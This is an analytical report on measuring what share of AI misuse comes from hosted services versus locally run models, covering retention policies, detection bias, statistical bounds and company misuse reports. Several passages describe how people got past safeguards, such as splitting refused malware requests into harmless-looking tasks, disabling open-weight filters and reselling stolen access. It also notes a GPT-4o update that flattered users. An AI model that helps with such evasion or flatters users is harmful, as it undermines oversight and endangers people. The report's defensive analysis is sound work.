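# How much AI misuse comes from hosted services and how much from locally run models

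## What counts as hosted and what counts as local?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. People misuse it to make sexual images of children and non-consenting adults, break into computer systems, run propaganda accounts and commit fraud. Some use a hosted service, where the model runs on someone else's computers and the user reaches it through an app, a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. Others run a model locally, on hardware they control, where no outside operator can see the requests. No agreed figure exists for how misuse as a whole divides between the two, and existing counts measure different things.

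When someone finds an AI-made fake or traces an AI-assisted attack, it matters whether a company could have seen it being made. If so, that company may hold an account name, a payment record and the wording of the request, and it had a chance to refuse. If not, investigators have the file itself and whatever they can recover from the maker's computer. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law on sexual imagery, makes much the same distinction between a "service", which a third party manages, and a "tool", which the user runs and configures directly.

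### What a hosted request leaves behind

When a user types a request into a hosted chatbot, the app attaches a credential that identifies the account, encrypts the message and sends it to the operator's data centre. The operator's servers decrypt it, check the account and usually run a classifier, a program that scores the text for signs of prohibited use. The model then produces an answer, another classifier may score it, and the servers send it back. The operator's machines normally hold the request in readable form while the model processes it. What the operator keeps afterwards depends on its policy.

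OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days by default. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. The company separately collects account, usage and billing data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps consumer chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its rules, and keeps the safety scores for up to seven years.

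An operator that "could have seen" a request may not have kept a record of it. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the operator does not store their prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that automated systems still check this traffic and that staff receive a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the content. The exception is images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which OpenAI keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent CSAM. Even when a service does log a request, an investigator who asks for the log in the third month may find that it has been deleted.

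When the same model runs on a private computer, there is no account to suspend, and no one else holds a log of its use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially disable any filters the developer shipped with the model. Any evidence is on the machine, so police have to find and seize it first. If they then find an image with a watermark (a signal that a developer builds into outputs so that someone can check their source later), they can learn which model produced it. Mai and colleagues note that this can help separate a person who made images from one who only downloaded them.

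Cost limits what people can run on their own computers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, needed at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total, while a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. Image models are far less demanding to customise. A user can train a LoRA, a small add-on file that adapts an existing model to a particular subject or style, from a few pictures on consumer hardware. People can therefore realistically make images or run a modest text model on a private computer, but mostly not the largest text models, which pushes those who want them towards hosted services or rented machines.

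### Open-weight is not the same as local

Whether a model is hosted or local depends on where a particular copy runs. An open-weight model can be both, because the public can download its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is available from its developer both as a service and as a download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so the model is nearly always hosted, and running it at home would normally require leaked or stolen weights.

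The distinction between hosted and local models blurs into the one between closed and open-weight models because writers usually compare closed, hosted models with open-weight models run locally. Casper and colleagues contrast closed models behind an API, where the developer can check customers' identities, watch for misuse and enforce its rules, with open-weight models, which nobody can monitor centrally. The developer does lose sight of a copy once someone downloads it, but someone else may be monitoring that copy. An investigator who can prove that a closed model made a picture can be almost certain it came from a hosted service, whereas a picture from an open-weight model could have been made on a home computer or through a commercial website with a customer database.

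The company that monitors a hosted model for misuse may not be the one that developed it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs many companies' models, open and closed, on its Bedrock service. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days but exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from that rule. Automated abuse checks may still apply to either kind, and AWS can suspend a customer. AWS does not pass the stored requests to the models' developers, so OpenAI may not know about a request to one of its closed models that AWS has on file.

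### The cases in between

Five arrangements fit neither pole neatly.

| Case | Who could see the misuse | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model served by its developer or a cloud company | The company that serves it, within its own logging rules | That company, though the user can switch hosts or download the weights |
| Model on a rented server | The renter; the cloud company sees the customer and the bill, and sees content only if it checks that product | The cloud company, by shutting the machine down |
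| Wrapper (a product that presents itself as its own AI but passes requests to another model) | The wrapper's operator; the model's operator sees the requests, often under one business account | Either operator |
| Stolen access to a paid account | The service's operator, under the victim's name; the victim may notice odd usage or charges | The operator or the victim, by cancelling the credential |
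| Someone else's unprotected server | The server's owner, if the owner keeps logs and reads them | The owner, or the company that supplies the machine or its connection |

Rented servers are the hardest to classify. Solaiman and colleagues use "self-hosting" for running a model either on one's own hardware or on a rented cloud machine, and the two feel similar to the user. But a cloud provider owns the rented machine, and how much it checks depends on the product. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated screening of customers' own deployments of one family of models, with no human access to the content. A bare rented machine usually has no such screening. Strictly speaking, it is not local, because the user does not control the hardware, but outsiders can see about as much of its use as they can with a local machine.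 Anyone counting misuse should state whether they classify rented machines as hosted or local.

With a wrapper, two operators each have part of the information about misuse. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers who build on its models to send a scrambled identifier for each user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that this lets the company block one person and leave the rest of the product running. Developers don't have to send the identifier, and those who sell wrappers to criminals have every reason not to. Without it, OpenAI may see a prohibited request but know only which business sent it.

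Misuse through stolen access is hosted misuse by any definition, but the account records would lead an investigator to the customer whose credentials were stolen rather than to the person misusing the service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company tracks as Storm-2139. Its members gathered customer credentials exposed in public sources, used them to enter accounts on AI services including Microsoft's own, altered what the services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unnamed defendants in December 2024, won a court order that let it seize a website the group relied on, and by February 2025 had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

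The last row of the table covers people who run a model on an internet-connected machine and forget to restrict access to it. A stranger who finds the model can use it like a hosted service, but there may be no operator monitoring its use.

### Counting images or counting people

The hosted share is the fraction of misuse events, over a stated period, that used a hosted service. Even if every case is sorted correctly, this share depends on what counts as one event, which might be a request, a file, an account, a victim or a whole campaign.

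Suppose one man makes 10,000 abusive images with a model on his own computer, and in the same month 500 people each make one with a hosted app. The app produced 500 of the 10,500 images, so the hosted share by image is about 5%. The hosted share by person is 500 out of 501, or about 99.8%. If each app user targeted a different victim and the man targeted twenty others, the hosted share by victim is 500 out of 520, or about 96%.

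The gap comes from intensity. If *H* people use hosted services and make *a* images each, while *L* people work locally and make *b* each, then

hosted share by person = *H* / (*H* + *L*)

hosted share by image = *Ha* / (*Ha* + *Lb*)

The two figures agree only when *a* equals *b* or when one of the groups is empty. Local users face no fees per image and no account bans, so the heaviest producers may well be among them, though that is a guess about behaviour and would need data. An analyst who counts files and a school that counts pupils could correctly report 5% and 99.8% for the same month. In practice, neither would know these totals, because some misuse events are more likely to be noticed than others.

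Campaigns are also hard to classify because one campaign can use several models. A fraud crew might draft its messages with a paid chatbot, translate them with a second one, and make profile photographs on a laptop with a downloaded image model. Almost all of the crew's requests may go to hosted services, but its campaign counts as both hosted and local. The share of campaigns with any hosted use and the share with any local use can therefore add up to more than 100%. Assigning each campaign to its "main" model brings the total back to 100%, but the analyst then has to judge which model mattered most.

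### What depends on the answer

The split between hosted and local misuse matters first for deciding how closely AI companies should watch their customers. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day storage of prompts and outputs for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, with exemptions for some customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Customers also have a serious objection, because banks and law firms hold material that their own rules forbid outsiders to read. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a compromise in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage and warnings go to the customer's staff. Storing everyone's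 prompts is easier to justify if the misuse it targets happens mainly on hosted services than if it happens mainly on private machines. Closer monitoring might also push some offenders to local models, which would lower the hosted share without reducing harm.

The dispute over releasing open weights depends on the same facts, though less directly than people tend to assume. The main argument against release is that it can't be undone. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models to show this. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version, but no one could withdraw its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded over three million times a month. In favor of release, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers can examine the models, speakers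 of neglected languages can adapt them, and users can keep sensitive data on their own devices. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the open-weight developer Z.AI, adds that defenders can run such models on their own systems when they respond to an attack. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for release in tiers, with more openness where developers have demonstrated safety.

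A high local share of misuse would not decide this argument, because it would describe models that are already out and that no decision about the next release can recall. The case for or against the next release depends on how much harm it would add to what people can already do. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk and consider it hard to estimate.

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to act within 48 hours on a valid request to remove an intimate image, whether a hosted service or a local model produced it. Action against the tools that produce such images does depend on which kind they are. A court can order the seizure of a hosted service's website, as it did for Microsoft, and a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, can delete a downloadable model built for abuse. Bengio and colleagues judge that such deletions significantly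 hinder casual users, but that a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The effect of a deletion therefore depends on how many offenders are casual and how many of those had already downloaded the model.

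## Why can the share not be read off from incident counts?

Suppose nine in ten of the AI misuse incidents that companies, hotlines and police forces recorded last year involved a hosted service. The hosted share of all misuse could still be different, because hosted and local incidents are probably not equally likely to be recorded. Only hosted services have an operator who might notice the misuse as it happens.

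### Correcting for unequal detection

Criminologists faced this problem long before AI, because victims do not report every crime. Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2012), in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*, estimated the actual number of burglaries in ten cities in North Carolina. They started from the fact that this number equals the burglaries known to the police divided by the probability that a victim reports one. A national survey put that probability at 57.3% for 2009, so 1,000 known burglaries implied about 1,745 actual ones.

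To correct a share, the analyst has to do this division twice, once for each kind of incident. The number to divide by is the detection probability, which is the chance that a misuse event enters a given dataset with its source correctly recorded. Say the dataset contains *N* incidents and a fraction *s* of them are hosted. If the detection probability is *p* for hosted incidents and *q* for local ones, there were about *sN*/*p* hosted incidents in reality and (1 − *s*)*N*/*q* local ones. The true hosted share is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Multiplying top and bottom by *p*/*N* makes the size of the dataset drop out and leaves only the ratio of the detection probabilities, *r* = *p*/*q*:

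true hosted share = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

For the analyst's 90%, *s* is 0.9. If hosted incidents are no easier to detect than local ones, *r* is 1 and the true share is also 90%. If they are nine times easier to detect, the true share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 9), or 50%, because the records contain nine hosted incidents for each local one, but each recorded local incident represents nine times as many real incidents as each recorded hosted one. If they are fifty times easier to detect, the true share is about 15%.

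| Detection ratio *r* | True share if 50% of records are hosted | If 90% are | If 99% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (local incidents five times easier to detect) | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 9 | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 50 | 2% | 15% | 66% |

A ratio of 50 is plausible because detection takes several steps and the ratios at each step multiply. Suppose people are four times as likely to notice a hosted incident as a local one, four times as likely to report it once they notice, and three times as likely to establish its source. Then *r* is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48.

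Nobody knows the real value of *r*, which differs from one harm to another. Someone who receives a fraudulent message may complain about it whether the model that wrote it was hosted or local. But a sexual image made on a home computer and never shared can go undetected forever, whereas a hosted service's classifier might have flagged it within seconds. Child-safety reports from online companies are an example of this one-sided detection.

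The ratio also depends on who compiled the data. A police unit that examines seized computers will find downloaded models easily but may overlook an account with a hosted service, which would put *r* below 1. If the true hosted share were 50%, a set of company reports with an *r* of 9 could be 90% hosted, and a set of police seizures with an *r* of 1/9 could be 10% hosted. The formula also assumes that the recorded sources are correct, so it does not account for errors made by fingerprinting tools.

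Brame and colleagues could look up a reporting rate because the national survey asks households about burglaries, including those they didn't report to the police. A similar survey of AI misuse would be hard to do because people who find a fake nude of themselves online usually can't tell whether it was made with an app or on a home computer. Offenders could tell, but they have obvious reasons not to answer honestly. Without a measured value, an analyst can still estimate a range for *r* and report the resulting range of shares. If *r* is between 2 and 20, a recorded share of 90% means a true share between 31% and 82%.

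Comparisons over time need the same care, because the reporting rate can change too. In Charlotte, the largest of the ten cities, recorded burglaries fell by 13% between 2010 and 2011, from 7,305 to 6,352, but the national reporting rate also fell, from 58.8% to 52.0%. After allowing for this, Brame and colleagues put the actual number of burglaries between 11,742 and 13,396 in 2010 and between 11,496 and 13,236 in 2011, so they could not tell whether burglary had fallen. In Asheville, the range rose from 735–838 to 1,004–1,156, and they concluded that burglary had increased.

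Suppose that half of all misuse is hosted, and that hosted misuse is nine times as likely to be recorded as local misuse (*r* = 9), so 90% of recorded incidents are hosted. Hosted services then improve their classifiers and catch twice as much. The recorded hosted share rises to about 95%, and a reader might conclude that offenders were moving to hosted services when only the classifiers had changed.

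### When the source is unknown

For many recorded incidents, nobody knows whether the model was hosted or run locally. An investigator may have a fake video and not know what made it. Suppose that out of 100 incidents, 30 are known to be hosted, 10 are known to be local, and 60 are unknown. Without further assumptions, an analyst can say only that the hosted share lies between 30%, if all 60 unknown incidents were local, and 90%, if all 60 were hosted. Dropping the unknown incidents gives a share of 75%, or 30 out of 40, but this assumes that they split the same way as the known ones.

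Economists call this partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow the range of its possible values, but not to a single point (Manski, 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*). *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Manski with pioneering the approach in 1989 and calls ranges like this one, which assume nothing about the missing cases, "worst case bounds".

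The lower bound is the hosted share among the known incidents multiplied by the fraction that are known, here 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. The upper bound adds the unknown fraction, 0.60, which gives 0.90. The width of the range equals the unknown fraction, so collecting more incidents doesn't narrow it if the same fraction is unknown. With 10,000 incidents and 60% of them unknown, the range would still be 60 percentage points wide. Investigators can narrow it by tracing the source of incidents already on file. If they traced 40 of the 60 unknowns and found 20 hosted and 20 local, the range would shrink to 50–70%.

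The misleading 75% rests on the assumption that the unknown incidents split between hosted and local in the same proportions as the known ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski argues that it is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by observation rather than experiment. It is especially doubtful here. Some incidents have a known source because a company found them in its logs, which can only happen if they were hosted, so the unknown incidents probably include a larger share of local cases than the known ones.

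That suspicion can narrow the range. If the analyst assumes only that the unknown incidents are no more often hosted than the known ones, at most 45 of the 60 are hosted, and the upper bound falls from 90% to the misleading figure of 75%. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. A reader who rejects this assumption can still use the 30–90% range.

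Combining datasets can also narrow the range. If one police force's incidents put the hosted share between 30% and 90%, another's put it between 20% and 55%, and the true share is the same in both areas, then it must lie between 30% and 55%, where the two ranges overlap. This narrower range depends on the assumption that the share is the same in both areas, so the analyst would need a reason to believe it. If the ranges did not overlap, the assumption would be false.

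Even a range of 30–90% rules out the claim that nearly all of the recorded incidents were local, and it shows that money would be better spent tracing sources than gathering more reports. The usual complaint about such ranges is that they are too wide to be useful, which is sometimes fair. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar approach to survey non-response in 1954, later played it down for roughly that reason.

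The bounds cover only recorded incidents. To estimate the hosted share of all misuse, the analyst still has to correct for detection, with *r* now referring only to an incident's chance of entering the records, whether or not anyone established its source. If *r* could be anywhere from 1 to 9, the range widens from 30–90% to about 5–90%. With no limit on *r*, the records barely limit the possible share. If the 100 recorded incidents came from a true total of 1,000, the hosted share of all misuse could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

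### Estimating a hidden total from two lists

That last calculation assumed a true total, which nobody would normally know. Capture-recapture estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Silverman (2014), in *Modern Slavery*, illustrates the method with a pond. Someone catches 100 fish, marks them and puts them back, then later catches another 100 and finds that 20 are marked. The second catch contained a fifth of the marked fish, so it presumably contained a fifth of all the fish, and the pond holds about 500.

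Now suppose that the police have a list of 200 misuse cases, a hotline has a list of 150, and 30 cases are on both. The hotline found 30 of the 200 police cases, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all cases, its 150 cases imply a total of 1,000:

estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) / cases on both = (200 × 150) / 30 = 1,000

The two lists contain 320 different cases between them, so the estimate is that another 680 are on neither.

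This works only if several assumptions hold. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025), a review by University of Nottingham researchers, sets out the main ones. The lists have to be independent, meaning that being on one does not change a case's chance of being on the other. If the police routinely pass cases to the hotline, the overlap might be 60 instead of 30, and the estimate would drop to 500. The population also has to be closed, so that both lists draw on the same cases over the same period.

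Analysts also have to match records correctly. If they fail to recognise 10 of the 30 shared cases, the estimate rises to 1,500. For AI misuse this could be the hardest condition to meet, because a company may list accounts while a hotline lists images.

Finally, every case should have the same chance of appearing on a given list. In practice, conspicuous cases tend to appear on both lists, while others stay almost invisible. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, studied a model in which each case has its own degree of visibility, the same for both lists. They proved that with two lists and a large population, ignoring these differences can only lower the estimate. In one of their examples, where the lists together catch 20% of cases, the estimate is five-ninths of the true total.

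### Why a company's log breaks the method

A company's log of misuse on its own service can never contain a case that involved only locally run models. Even the model of differing visibility in Binette and Steorts does not allow for this, because it gives every case a nonzero chance of appearing on every list.

Suppose there are 1,000 hosted cases and 4,000 local ones. The company's log contains 200 of the hosted cases. A hotline, working independently, finds 15% of hosted cases (150) but only 1.5% of local ones (60). Its list has 210 cases, 30 of which are also in the log. The formula gives a total of 200 × 210 / 30 = 1,400, but the true total is 5,000.

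The overlap with the log shows how good the hotline is at finding hosted cases. The formula then applies that rate to local cases, where it is wrong. In general, when one list is a log of hosted cases only and the two lists are otherwise independent,

estimated total = hosted total + (local total / *r*)

where *r* is the second list's own detection ratio, 10 in this example. The estimate is correct only if *r* is 1, so the analyst has to know the very thing that was missing to begin with. The method does not improve the estimate of the hosted share either. The 1,000 hosted cases make up 71% of the estimated 1,400, which is exactly the hosted share of the hotline's own list. The true share is 20%.

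If the hotline records sources, the analyst can discard its local cases and compare the 150 hosted ones with the log. That gives 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000, the correct number of hosted cases. But the result would be the same however many local cases there were. To estimate local misuse, the analyst would need two lists that can both contain local cases, such as police seizures and hotline reports. Police and hotlines may well pass cases to each other, which would mean the lists are not independent.

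### The dispute over modern slavery in the UK

The UK government's estimate of modern slavery shows what this method can do for a hidden crime when any list could in principle contain any victim. In 2013 the National Crime Agency knew of 2,744 potential victims. Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to the Home Office, sorted them into five lists by who had reported them: local authorities, non-governmental organisations, the police and the Agency, other government bodies, and the public. Only 221 people were on more than one list.

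With more than two lists, an analyst can relax the assumption of independence by using the data to identify which pairs of lists overlap more or less than they would by chance. This extension is called multiple systems estimation. Silverman found, for example, that victims known to a local authority were more likely than others to be known to the police, perhaps because the two refer cases to each other. The resulting estimate was 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims, and it became part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. Silverman called the findings tentative because nobody could easily verify the model's assumptions.

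Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, tested the procedure on 10,000 artificial datasets that resembled the British one but had a known hidden number of 8,432. Its estimates averaged 12,193, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true number only 39.1% of the time. This happened because the procedure treated a pair of lists as dependent only if the data gave significant evidence for it, then calculated the interval as though the choice of pairs was certain to be right. Allowing for dependence between every pair raised the 39.1% to 94.4%, but widened the interval for the real data to between 6,155 and 20,761.

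Whitehead and colleagues then chose the model in another equally standard way, starting with many terms, including some for dependence among three lists at once, and removing those that contributed little. This gave an estimate of 5,552 victims, with an interval from 4,407 to 7,485 that does not overlap the official range. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for this purpose and suggested tracking the number of known victims instead.

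*Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020) is a reply defending the method. *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* (Silverman, 2020) reports that a small minority of the models an analyst could choose lead to noticeably different estimates, and that someone who fits the data by another method may end up with one of them.

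Binette and Steorts found evidence for both sides. They tested several versions of the method on groups whose size was known. For instance, they took the 94 people on the British local authority list and tried to estimate that number from the 40 who also appeared on other lists. They judged the results across 11 such groups from three countries "highly encouraging", though the groups were small and excluded anyone whom no agency had ever found. But when they applied an updated version of Silverman's procedure to the full British data, they concluded that its narrow interval was apparently "a fluke", since adding or removing a few cases made it much wider. They also stressed that every version needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and that researchers cannot use the data to test it.

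The criticisms seem strong enough that 10,000 to 13,000 should not be treated as a precise range, but they do not show that the true number lies outside it. Whitehead and colleagues prefer tracking known victims, which has the same weakness as counting recorded burglaries. Referrals of potential victims in the UK rose from 552 in 2009 to 19,125 in 2024, which could reflect more victims, better identification or both, according to the review for the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner.

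That review still recommends multiple systems estimation for the UK, but the Home Office would first have to change how it keeps records. It currently merges several referrals of the same person into one entry, which erases the overlap the method depends on. Anyone estimating hidden AI misuse this way should record every organisation that reported a case, even after removing duplicates.

### What would happen if one route closed

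Governments and companies often want to know the hosted share because they are deciding whether to restrict hosted services or locally run models. Even a perfectly measured share would not show how much misuse a restriction would prevent, because users can switch from one to the other. At least one influence operation continued after a hosted model refused a request.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 incidents use hosted services and 30 use local models. If hosted services became impossible to misuse, and 60% of the hosted incidents went ahead on local models instead, 42 of the 70 would still happen. Total misuse would fall by 28%. If local models vanished instead, and none of their users could get past the safeguards on hosted services, misuse would fall by 30%. Closing the less common route would prevent slightly more. In general,

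fraction of misuse prevented = share of the route × (1 − fraction that continues by another route)

The second term describes what people would do in a situation that has not happened. Manski treats this as another case of missing data and applies the same kind of bounds. If hosted services closed, the 30 local incidents would presumably continue, but nobody has observed what would happen to the other 70. They might all stop or all move elsewhere, so the closure would prevent between 0% and 70% of misuse. The hosted share is therefore only an upper bound on the effect.

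Even the ceiling holds only if people do no more after they switch than before. A person who loses access to a paid app might make many more images on a private computer. If one in ten of the hosted incidents led to ten local ones, total misuse would not fall. Closing a single hosted service would probably reduce misuse even less, since its users could move to another without learning to run a model themselves.

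One way to study switching is to observe what happens when a service closes or tightens its rules. Researchers often compare the change in the affected group with the change in a similar, unaffected group. They must assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which Manski calls questionable. Even if the assumption holds, the result applies only to places where the rules changed.

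Unequal detection would distort the comparison for AI misuse as well. Suppose investigators detect 45% of hosted incidents and 5% of local ones. If 70 of 100 incidents were hosted and 30 were local, they would record 33. If every hosted user then switched to a local model and carried on as before, they would record 5. Recorded incidents would fall by about 85%, even though the actual number was still 100.

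## What do AI companies' misuse reports measure?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish accounts of people they have caught misusing AI. Their investigators could often read the offenders' requests, which outsiders almost never can. But a case normally appears only if the company noticed it, understood it, tied it to an actor and chose to publish it. Nearly all the cases found in a company's logs involve hosted models, because those logs can't contain purely local misuse.

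### How a case reaches a report

A case usually starts with an automated flag, an outside tip or an investigation already under way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has examples of each. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and staff then investigated the platform that had sent it. Of the nine influence operations in the report, Anthropic found seven through its own detection systems and investigations. It learned of the other two from tips, one from OpenAI and one from a group that tracks the Russian mercenary company Wagner.

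Classifiers are most likely to miss misuse that looks ordinary one request at a time. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to the model read like those of a normal companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. An Iranian malware developer had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got further by splitting the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic eventually found both operations, so they show how misuse can get past a classifier, but not how often the company misses it altogether.

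Investigators then have to work out what the user was doing, largely from what the user typed, which is good evidence of intentions but poor evidence of results. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia. The operators' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Similarly, Anthropic can watch influence operations being built but cannot follow them after they go live. Totals of victims or losses compiled from such reports may therefore rest on offenders' exaggerated claims.

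Investigators next decide which accounts belong together, and this determines how many cases they count. Sometimes the link is strong. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a weaker link, in which an account on the social network X had posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI thought this was not enough to connect the two, so its reports treat them as separate operations. If the same people ran both, the count is one too high. A less cautious investigator would more often group unrelated accounts together, which would make the count too low.

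The company then bans the accounts, but this doesn't always stop the people behind them. The operator of the virus researchers' platform returned to Anthropic's service within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities. If a company doesn't recognise a returning user, it will count one actor twice. A company may also ban a misuser for a reason other than the misuse. Most of the dating studio's accounts came from networks that resell access in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and Anthropic often closes such accounts as part of its general enforcement against account abuse. If it does so before anyone reads the requests, the team that writes the reports probably never learns of the misuse.

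The last step, selection for publication, may distort the picture most. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and calls them the most notable and novel it has found. Anthropic (2025) likewise described the cases in its August 2025 report as sophisticated and deeply investigated. This selection makes sense for reports meant to warn other defenders, who don't need repeated accounts of the same simple scam, but it makes the reports nearly useless for estimating proportions. A technique that was novel in 2025 could drop out of the 2026 reports because it had become common, and a reader who counted cases would think its use had declined.

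### What the three companies publish

OpenAI has the best-known running total of misuse cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag et al., 2025) reports that the company "disrupted and reported over 40 networks" between February 2024 and October 2025. A year earlier, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2024) counted more than 20 operations since the start of 2024. Forty networks in twenty months is about two a month, which probably reflects how many cases a small team can investigate and write up more than how many there were. A "network" can range from a handful of accounts to a scam business with several departments.

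Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on misuse of Google's own model, Gemini, as well as the group's wider research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations that have been hacked. It gives examples but no overall totals.

| Company | Period | What it counts | Harms covered | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2024 to October 2025 for the running total | Networks | Influence operations, scams, cyber operations, surveillance and coercion by authoritarian governments | Networks it disrupted but did not report |
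| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 for the latest report | Actors or groups, with accounts or messages for some | Cyber and influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, copying of its models | Typical misuse |
| Google | Mainly February to May 2026 for the May report | Individual examples | Cyber and influence operations, attacks on AI systems | Overall totals |

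The harms in the table do not include sexual images of children or adults. AI companies report child sexual abuse material through a separate channel, and Claude could not generate images in the period Anthropic covered. These reports therefore provide almost no information on two of the five harms that matter most here.

Because Google also investigates break-ins, it can find AI misuse that did not involve its own service. In one case it found an attack program that exploited a previously unknown software flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that the attacker had used an AI model, because the code was full of tutorial-style comments and included an invented severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini, so the attacker could have used another company's service or a model on their own computer. Such evidence can include local misuse, but it often doesn't show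 which model was used.

OpenAI's more recent reports tend to be narrower. Its February 2026 report had seven case studies, and its June report had two, both about Chinese operations that had joined American arguments over AI and technology policy. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the company's August ban of a group of Russian users who were promoting a dubious think tank. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* added one Russian and one Iranian operation. Nine of these twelve cases are influence operations, but OpenAI chose the subjects, so this share doesn't show how common propaganda is relative to other misuse.

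An operation can appear in one of these reports even if AI did not do most of its work. The Russian operation in the October report ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

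A lack of reports is even harder to interpret than a count. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of research on its service that could support biological weapons, and wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously disclosed evidence of this kind. A tally of company reports a month earlier might have shown zero cases, even though the research was already going on and several of the bans dated from May. A company that publishes little may have little misuse, may not look for it, or may prefer not to discuss it. Some disclosures also appear outside regular reports, as when Microsoft described the Storm-2139 group after suing its members.

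Companies also have interests in what they disclose. In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of copying its models, and OpenAI's June report is about people who spread false stories about the company. I see no reason to think either company made up its evidence, and both published details that others can partly check, such as web domains or public posts. But the logs are private, and each company chooses which cases get a long report.

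### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and staff investigations found the accounts. The team summarised what each user had done, then matched each summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations.

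Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Far fewer had used it in the later stages of an attack, with 54 (6.5%) asking for help moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. So this group used AI mostly to prepare attacks. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The 67% is based on a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned, chosen because there was enough detail about their activity to match it to the catalogue. An account whose user gave up after two refusals would be unlikely to qualify. People who had long working sessions, as is common when writing malware, were probably more likely to be included.

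Without the total number of bans, an analyst can only calculate worst-case bounds like those described earlier. Suppose Anthropic had banned 1,664 accounts for cyber misuse, twice the 832 counted. If none of the other 832 had developed malware, the share of banned accounts that did would be 34%, and if all of them had, it would be 84%. Even an exact figure would cover only the people Anthropic caught.

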